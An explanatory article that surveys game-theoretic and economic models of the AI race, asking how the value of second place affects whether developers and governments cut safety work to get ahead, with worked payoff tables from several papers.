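# Is the AI race winner-take-all? What first and second place are worth, and how developers and governments behave

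## What a winner-take-all AI race would be

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). It is winner-take-all if whoever gets there first captures nearly all the value. Many people who argue for speed in AI describe the race this way. US President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the claim more precisely in 2024, writing that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily important tasks. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's claim in order to dispute it.

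Company leaders use similar language. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he said were necessary to win the AGI race (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

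Others use "race" in a weaker sense. Two members of the US Congress describe an "indefinite race", which has no finish line (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say*). The economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas (reported in Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). The law professors Arbel and Tokson go further and reject the metaphor, because they expect knowledge to leak from leaders to followers and the rewards of a temporary lead to be small (2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

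These people disagree about what first place is worth. What the contenders believe it is worth and what they do are separate questions, since a developer can race hard for a prize that does not exist. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the people building AI are plainly racing, but that going fast is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. What developers and governments say can also differ from what they do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his company and its rivals must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the same leaders were still racing to make their systems more powerful. Similarly, the Trump administration has proclaimed a race for dominance but allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to ship its capable H200 chips to China under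 certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

### Two meanings of second place

"Second place" can mean a final result or a current position. The second-place payoff is what a contender still gets if a rival builds AGI first and no catastrophe follows. A country that did not build AGI might still buy it, copy it or adopt it later, and Abraham and colleagues count such gains as the second mover's reward. A trailing developer is one that is behind now, whatever the final payoffs. Trailing developers sometimes end up ahead. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google in generative AI.

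If second place is worth almost as much as first, neither the leader nor the follower has much reason to skip safety tests to finish a month sooner. But if second place is worth nothing, even a leader that is far ahead has a reason to hurry, because it would get nothing if it were overtaken.

The effect of being behind is harder to predict. A trailing developer might gamble and cut its testing, because a careful second place is worth nothing to it. If the gap looks too wide to close, it might give up the frontier and spend its money elsewhere. It might also wait and copy the leader at a fraction of the cost, which makes sense mainly when second place is still worth something. So if a trailing developer takes more risks than the leader, that alone does not show that a low second-place payoff is the reason. A policy can also change either the gap or the second-place payoff without changing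 the other. Limits on chip exports may push a rival further behind, and a promise to share the benefits of AGI raises the payoff for finishing second.

### How first place could take everything

Arguments for a winner-take-all race rely on one or more of three routes.

The first is market lock-in. A company that arrives early could sign up most customers. If each new user made the product more useful to the others (a network effect), rivals with equally good models would struggle to win those customers over. The early company might also set technical standards that later entrants have to follow, which Abraham and colleagues include among the rewards of moving first.

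Another route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. If each generation helps build the next one faster, which Rendall and colleagues call an "intelligence explosion", a lead of a few months could widen until no rival could close it.

A state with far better AI might also gain military dominance by neutralising a rival's nuclear deterrent. It might locate and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every incoming missile.

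The last two routes could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Market lock-in alone would more likely produce a very rich company. The routes can also combine, for instance if self-improving AI designs the weapons. But each route depends on a different kind of lead, and people who say that a country "leads in AI" seldom specify which kind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises this objection to Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

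### The contenders

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. As of December 2026, the leading ones are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI also compete, and Amazon builds its own models as well as renting out computing power. The main Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba's AI teams. PolitiFact reported that estimates in January 2026 put Chinese models six to 18 months behind American ones. The best-known European contender is Mistral, in Paris.

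These companies compete, and governments treat some of them as national champions in a contest between states. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes much of the company race to the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Executives often tie this rivalry to the one between states. According to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, Altman presents the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports. However, Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than AGI). They warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

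The two levels matter because the same outcome can have a different value on each. If Anthropic reaches AGI just before OpenAI, OpenAI has come second but the United States has come first. A government might reasonably not care which of its companies wins, even if the result decides whether one of them survives. The losing company might also reasonably describe its own defeat as a defeat for the country.

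### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether it makes sense to cut safety work depends partly on what the rival does, and game theory is the standard tool for such problems. In a simple model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. This first mover receives a payoff *A*, and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being the first mover. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

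The table shows one country's expected payoffs in the model, using the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 1/4. The rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Cautious | 7 | 5 |
| Cautious | Fast | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | Fast | 5 | 3 |

For example, the 7 in the second row is a 75% chance of 10 plus a 25% chance of 2, minus the cost of 1.

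In a Nash equilibrium, no contender can gain by changing only its own choice. When the shared cost is 1, a contender that goes fast gets 7 instead of 6 against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a fast one. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go fast. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each contender gets 5 although each would get 6 if both were cautious.

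With a shared loss of 3, a country's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival is cautious, the country gets 6 from caution and 5 from speed, but if the rival is fast, it gets 1 from caution and 3 from speed. There are now two equilibria, one where both countries are cautious and one where both are fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. With these numbers, caution is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above two in three.

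In general, the model is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left side, which is 2 in the example, is the extra expected reward from accelerating while the rival does not. If *c* is larger, the game is a stag hunt.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar split from a different starting point. Each side either builds superintelligence or pauses, and if both pause, neither gains or loses anything. Let *W* be the gain from winning with an AI that stays under control, and *D* the loss if the winner loses control of it. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 50% only if the two are equal. The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who concluded, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash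 had argued that a mutual halt makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

The loser's payoff does not appear in that threshold, whereas *B* matters a great deal in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model. The difference arises because caution has different effects in the two models. In the essay's model, two cautious sides stop the race, so neither has a second place to fear. In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, and two cautious countries each still have an even chance of losing. The second-place payoff therefore has more effect on the temptation to speed up when caution only slows the race. Even in the essay's model, though, a worse defeat makes pausing alone more dangerous, so each side needs more confidence in the other before it will stop.

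Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of problem a "trust dilemma" and treat the winner-take-all argument as a reason not to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race raises the risks of both war between great powers and losing control of the AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

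In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so an agreement needs penalties or changed payoffs. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break the promise as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so the hard part is verification. But contenders act on the payoffs they believe in, and those beliefs may differ. If one contender sees little danger and the other knows this, both will race. For example, if one country thinks the shared cost is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will go fast regardless. The second, if it knows this, will go fast too, because a payoff of 3 is better than a payoff of 1.

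### What the evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but the modeller chooses the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out private information, contenders beyond the first two, and the possibility that a follower profits from the leader's work. In an experiment, a researcher can change one payoff and see whether behaviour changes, although volunteers playing for small sums and language models playing for points are weak stand-ins for a chief executive or a cabinet. Market and capability data record how long leads have lasted so far, but cannot rule out a future lead that lasts because AI has begun to improve itself. Developers' recorded conduct is the most direct evidence of how they act under pressure, but it rarely isolates a motive. A rushed release may reflect fear of a rival, demands from investors or honest confidence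 that the model is safe. Officials tailor speeches to an audience, so budgets and export rules, which require a government to give something up, are usually better evidence of what it believes.

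## Models of what second place is worth

In the main formal models of the AI race, developers take fewer risks when the loser keeps more of the value. How much this helps depends on how close the contenders are and on whether every loser gets a share or only the runner-up.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

In the RAND model, each country has only two speeds. Real developers can cut safety work by a little or a lot, and how much they need to cut depends on how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of how much to cut.

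In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

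In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, but at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the race is winner-take-all. Second place is therefore worth 1 − *e* as a fraction of first place. In the RAND model's terms, *A* is 1, *B* is 1 − *e*, and the gap between them is *e*.

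The enmity parameter *e* can represent hatred or, equally well, the profits or military power that a team believes it would lose by coming second.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and a surviving loser gets 1 − *e*. Overtaking therefore pays if

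*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

A leader that is any safer than Δ/*e* will lose the race. The leader also has no wish to be less safe than it must be, since that only adds risk. So it settles at Δ/*e*, or at complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. (Riskier equilibria exist too, but in those the runner-up has cut its own safety so far that it would be worse off winning than losing.)

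The table shows what happens when the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2.

| Enmity *e* | Loser's payoff if the AI works | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would also give it 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. The leader also does better as second place becomes more valuable, because it no longer has to take risks to stay in front.

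Whether a given second-place payoff is enough to keep the leader safe depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of *e* = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 is completely safe, while one with a lead of 0.05 runs a 90% risk of disaster. If the two teams are exactly level, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, and teams gain little by cutting corners. With two teams and µ = 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% at *e* = 1, 42% at *e* = 0.5 and 19% at *e* = 0.2.

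Those averages assume that capabilities are public. If no team knows even its own capability, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es*. With *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). For two teams with µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% at *e* = 1 and zero at *e* = 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk only from 67% to 56%. A better second place reduces the danger in all three cases, but by very different amounts.

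### Sharing the winnings

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Developers could also reduce it by promising some of the winnings to others in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a promise in 2020, called a windfall clause, in which developers commit to donating a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to the Armstrong model.

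The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies may value the donated money less than money they keep, and the discount is *e*<sub>wc</sub>. At *e*<sub>wc</sub> = 0.4, for instance, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to each of them, whether they won or lost. The winner's prize is then worth 1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub>, and the winner is ahead of the losers by (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the new effective enmity:

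*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*e*<sub>wc</sub>).

In the winner-take-all row of the table, *e* = 1, Δ = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If *e*<sub>wc</sub> is 0.4, a pledge of half the prize cuts effective enmity to 0.625 and the risk to 68%. To remove the risk completely, effective enmity has to fall to 0.2, which takes a pledge of about 87%. The winner's expected payoff then rises from 0.2 to 0.65. It keeps only a small part of the prize, but it also values the good done with the rest, and without the pledge it would probably have destroyed the prize.

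The donations lower the risk only if the companies see some value in them. If they see none, *e*<sub>wc</sub> is 1 and the formula returns the original *e*, so destroying half the prize would leave the risk unchanged. Safety in this model depends on how much worse losing is than winning in proportional terms, not on the size of the prize.

Bova and colleagues also work out when companies would sign. With two companies, µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize before they know who is ahead if *e*<sub>wc</sub> is at most about 0.4. Once capabilities are known, a leader that would otherwise take some risk gains from a suitable pledge if *e*<sub>wc</sub> is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety without the clause. That threshold is always at least 0.5. But a leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe gains nothing by signing.

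The clause in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs. The companies must also expect the winner to pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This is a serious weakness because the promise to share matters most if first place brings a decisive strategic advantage, and in that case no court can make the winner share it.

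### A race among three companies

In the Armstrong model, developers go faster by sacrificing safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University instead holds each company's safety effort fixed and lets the company choose how fast to go. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety, chooses a share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about safety by the time it reaches each new level of capability.

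One company wins a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. If no catastrophe happens, every company also keeps a value *B*, so the winner ends up with Π + *B* and each loser with *B*. In Gan's baseline, Π is three times *B*, so second place is worth a quarter of first.

Arriving first improves a company's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ, the contest sensitivity, measures how strongly an earlier arrival raises the chance of winning. (Economists call this a logit contest.) At κ = 0 every company has the same chance, and when κ is very large the first to arrive almost always wins. At Gan's baseline of κ = 0.075 a month, a company that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

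A race can fall short of winner-take-all because the losers keep a lot (*B* is large) or because customers can switch to a better model that arrives later (κ is small).

Each company maximises

exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

*H* is the industry's cumulative hazard, so exp(−*H*) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. *T* is the month in which the company arrives, *p* is its chance of winning the prize, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all companies.

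To find where the race settles, suppose *N* companies are level and one considers arriving a month sooner. Let *V* be the cumulative hazard that the industry would save if all of them took a month longer. One company on its own changes the hazard by only *V*/*N*, so that is its cost. It gains *r* because it waits a month less. It also gains κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from better odds of winning, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to own. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by *N* gives

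*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If the companies had to follow one common speed, they would stop where *V* = *r*, because none could gain on the others. Two things push racing companies beyond that point. First, a company that speeds up counts its own possible loss but not the losses of the other *N* − 1. This hazard externality turns *r* into *Nr*. Second, the company is rewarded for taking the prize from rivals, which adds the last term, κ(*N* − 1)π. With three companies, *r* = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the right side comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. So a racing company waits another month only if the delay would reduce risk by 33 times as much as a common rule would require.

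The table shows Gan's results for three companies. In the second-place rows, contest sensitivity stays at its baseline value.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (second place worth a quarter of first) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest sensitivity halved | 8% | 49% |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 95% | 81% |
| Second place worth half of first | 8% | 49% |
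| Second place worth a tenth of first | 95% | 81% |
| Prize does not depend on speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 6% |

Halving κ has the same effect as raising the value of second place from a quarter to a half of first, because both changes halve the product κπ, and the condition depends only on that product. A market in which customers switch easily would therefore reduce racing about as much as a large payoff for second place. Making the race more winner-take-all adds only six points to the risk, partly because the companies run out of computing power to move into research.

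Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, choosing κ so that racing companies reach it. The model therefore shows how the danger would change with the prize if this starting point were right, but it gives no evidence about how dangerous the real race is. This relationship between prize and danger also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not, a month's delay would not reduce the risk, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

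The share of the added risk that comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If he first makes each company count all of the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that bears only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's average share drops to 44%, so companies' failure to count all of the hazard they create explains more of the gap than the contest does.

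In this model, raising second place above a quarter of first would make three level companies all go slower, but each would be less inclined to slow down when another does. If one slows slightly, the other two also slow when Π is more than three times *B*, but speed up when it is less. The slowdown improves their odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. It also moves those odds closer to even, where a head start helps most. When *B* is large, the better odds add little to what they could lose, so the temptation to speed up is stronger.

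### Who gets the second prize

Economists have studied second prizes for over a century, usually asking how a sponsor can get the most effort from entrants. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) answered his question for a contest in which each entrant knows its own ability but not the others', and the sponsor divides a fixed sum to get the highest total effort.

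If the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or more slowly, the sponsor should put all the money into first prize. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last (convex costs), two or more prizes may draw out more effort. A second prize makes the most able contestants try less hard, because they were likely to come first anyway and first prize is now smaller. But it makes contestants of middling ability try harder, and with convex costs their extra effort can outweigh the effort lost at the top.

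A contest sponsor wants more effort, but anyone worried about an AI race wants less, because effort here means speed. The results still apply because, as Moldovanu and Sela point out, the contestants' behaviour does not depend on the sponsor's goal. Where a single prize produces the most effort, any sharing of the prize slows the race. This may not hold when costs are convex, which may well be the realistic case for AI. Gan, for example, assumes that a company must quadruple its research computing power to double its pace.

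This problem doesn't arise with only two contestants. The loser gets the second prize without having to beat anyone, so effort depends only on the difference between the prizes, just as risk depends on *e* in the Armstrong model. With three or more, somebody has to beat a rival to come second. *Incentive effects of second prizes* (Szymanski and Valletti, 2004) shows that when one of three contestants is very strong, a second prize can be the best way to get the most effort from every contestant. This is probably because the two weaker contestants have little hope of coming first, and a favourite with no serious challenger can relax.

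A second prize may therefore speed up a race if only the runner-up gets it. In the Armstrong and Gan models, all the losers get the same amount, so none of them has to hurry to collect it. A government that promised contracts to the two best AI companies would give the third a reason to race for second place, whereas a promise to share the gains with every company or every country would not. Contest theorists likewise consider payments to the last-placed contestant a waste of prize money because they always weaken incentives.

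In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let each contestant choose both its effort and how variable its results will be. A company might develop a proven design further, or bet on a new one that could fail completely. With this choice, a winner-take-all contest produces the most expected effort for every cost curve they analyse, including convex ones. A contestant can aim for a very high result by gambling, instead of relying on effort alone, which becomes steeply more costly. That removes the reason several prizes could produce more effort when costs are convex. Kim and colleagues also find that more unequal prizes make results more variable.

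There is some empirical evidence of this. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons compared a single large prize for innovation with several smaller ones of the same total value. According to NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), the single prize led to more risk-taking and more novel projects. But these contestants risked only their own results. Neither the theory nor the comparison covers the risk to other people's lives when a developer skips safety tests.

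### Whether a better second place attracts more entrants

If losers still do well, companies or states that would have stayed out may decide to compete. More contenders usually mean a smaller gap between the best two, and in the Armstrong model a smaller gap means less safety. A policy that makes each contender more careful could therefore still make the race more dangerous overall if it attracts more contenders.

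Azmat and Möller, in *Competition amongst Contests*, model two contests that compete for the same pool of entrants. A contest that splits its prize money attracts more entrants, unless luck alone decides the outcome. But splitting the money also reduces the effort of any given set of entrants, and this loss outweighs the effort the newcomers add, so a single prize still produces the most total effort. The model's entrants are identical and have costs proportional to effort, so the result leaves out the middling contestants who try harder for a second prize when costs are convex.

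An experiment in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) points the other way. Students at Purdue University earned money by adding two-digit numbers. In one contest, the best of four won $20. In the other, the four split $20 in proportion to their correct answers. Students could decline to enter and take 40 cents per answer instead. Splitting the prize attracted more entrants and produced more correct answers in total, mostly because weaker students were more willing to enter. Stronger students performed about the same under both rules.

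The shared prize in this experiment rewarded every extra answer, so even a student with no hope of coming first had a reason to hurry. An AI company whose sales depend on how good its model is may be in a similar position. A fixed payment to every loser might attract entrants, but it would not make them go faster once they had joined.

In the Armstrong model, enough new entrants would cancel the benefit of a lower *e*. With two teams, µ = 1 and public capabilities, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 67% to 42%. Adding teams raises the risk again, and it takes five teams to bring it back to 67%. If no team knows any capability, the risk depends on *e* multiplied by the number of teams, so doubling the number of teams cancels the halving of *e*. These calculations assume that newcomers are as capable on average as the existing teams. Cason and colleagues found that the shared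 prize mainly attracted weaker entrants, who would come close to the leader less often.

Gan's condition can be tested the same way. With three companies, raising second place from a quarter to a half of first lowers the right side of the condition from about 8.3% to 4.5% a month. If every newcomer also keeps the full value *B*, it takes nine companies to bring the right side back to about 8.3%. But if the winner and losers all share a fixed fund, each newcomer makes losing worse for the rest, and five companies are enough. The objection is therefore stronger against a fixed fund than against a market that has room for many profitable companies.

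An innovation race can slow down even as more companies join it. In *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) examine whether an original inventor should have to share the market with others who later make the same invention independently. They argue that sharing "may turn the innovation race into a waiting game" and lead companies to duplicate one another's research. Because they count both effects as drawbacks, they favour winner-take-all in many circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. For AI, the waiting could be a benefit if developers used the time to make their systems safer. The duplication would still be a drawback, and a larger one than in most industries if each additional project built dangerous models.

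## Leader and follower in a two-party race

In the models above, each contender chooses once how much risk to take or how fast to go. Real developers can change course when they see a rival pull ahead or fall behind. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how competitors respond to each other's progress, mainly in patent races, where companies compete to make an invention that only the first can patent.

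### Why a small lead can end a race

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make a rival give up. In their simplest model, two companies pay a steady cost for research, and one starts slightly earlier than the other. A company's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience. A company with no rival would expect a profit, but if both carry on until one succeeds, both expect a loss.

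The leader is the first to reach the level of experience at which continuing is profitable even against an active rival. It will not quit after that, so the follower, which would still lose money by continuing, will have to. Because the follower can foresee this, it quits at the start to avoid wasting money, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

This reasoning fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. If research has several stages, a lucky follower could finish the first stage before the leader does. A follower could also speed up before the leader notices. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each company can take zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each sees the other's progress only after the period ends. A follower that is two or more steps behind gives up, because it would still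 be behind even if it took two steps before the leader could respond.

A follower one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits. If it always quit, the leader would slow down to save money, and the follower could then draw level by sprinting. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would have no reason to try. When the companies are level and close to the finish, both sprint. As the reporting delay approaches zero, even the smallest lead again decides the race.

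Whether a lead is decisive depends on more than distance from the finish. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) modelled two players who take turns to advance, and found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Who wins also depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that values the prize enough can therefore make a rival closer to the finish give up, as Vickers (1985) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*.

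When progress depends partly on luck, the follower usually keeps trying, but not as hard as the leader. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) likewise found that both companies work harder if the follower catches up.

Vickers calculates the size of these effects in a three-stage race. A company with one stage left works 43% less hard if its rival is one stage behind than if they are level, and 75% less hard if its rival is two stages behind. A company with one stage left wins about 80% of the time if its rival has two left.

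If a slower leader is also more careful, these results suggest that a wide gap makes an AI race safer, as in the Armstrong model. But the patent models don't include a shared catastrophe. They also give the loser nothing, so a follower that quits saves its research costs and gives up only a small chance of winning. An AI company that can make a good profit in second place has less reason to quit.

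### Gambling to catch up

A follower may also have a choice between steady progress and a long shot. In American football, a Hail Mary pass is a desperate long throw by a team that is about to lose. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each contender can advance at a steady rate or take a risky step that might move it forwards or backwards. Staying in the race costs money, and only the contender currently ahead can win.

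A follower that stays in the race always gambles, even if the risky step is worse on average than steady progress. If it chose steady progress, the leader could do the same, and the follower would be spending money on a race it would lose because the gap would never close. The follower quits once the gap is wide enough, but a larger prize makes it stay in and keep gambling at wider gaps. If the risky step is slightly better on average than steady progress, the leader may also gamble when the follower is close to quitting, to try to drive it out.

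Liu also considers a prize for the loser, which in this model is paid only if the loser has stayed in the race. Adding this prize without changing the winner's makes the follower stay in longer. A reward for second place could therefore prolong the gambling if a company must keep racing to collect it.

As in the prize contests above, a contender that takes the gamble risks only its own results. But skipping safety tests could also cause a disaster that harms the follower itself, so a company that expects to survive in second place has more to lose by skipping them.

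### Racing and pacing under a shared danger

Pacing means advancing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. Several heads of AI companies urged it in September 2026. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would pace out of self-interest, without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

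There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. If it exceeds this safety threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on the leader's capability, so the follower can catch up without adding to it.

The race is not winner-take-all. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability grows, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. If α = 2 and β = 1, a follower that is 0.1 units of capability behind earns 74% as much as the leader. A follower that is 1 unit behind earns only 5% as much.

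Suppose the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs, is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both advance at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they avoid the danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth but exposes them to the hazard λ. If λ is smaller than that gain, the companies race, and they do not keep to speed *g* in any equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study.

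A second cutoff applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race whatever the leader does. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the follower catches up. If λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α, slowing down pays even against this rival, so a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. (If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

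In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. While it waits, a leader at the threshold usually advances at speed *g*, and one slightly above the threshold pauses. Both companies then advance at the same speed as safety knowledge. The leader accepts losing its lead because doing so gets it a safe future in which both companies keep earning.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *g* = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both equilibria exist. The leader is at the threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind. The table shows what each course of action is worth to the leader, in units of its current profit.

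| What the leader does | What happens next | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Both race, and the follower never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows to the speed of safety | The follower catches up, then both pace | 0.370 |
| Slows to the speed of safety | The follower catches up, then both race | 0.340 |

Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the follower also slows down, but its worst choice if the follower keeps racing, as in a stag hunt.

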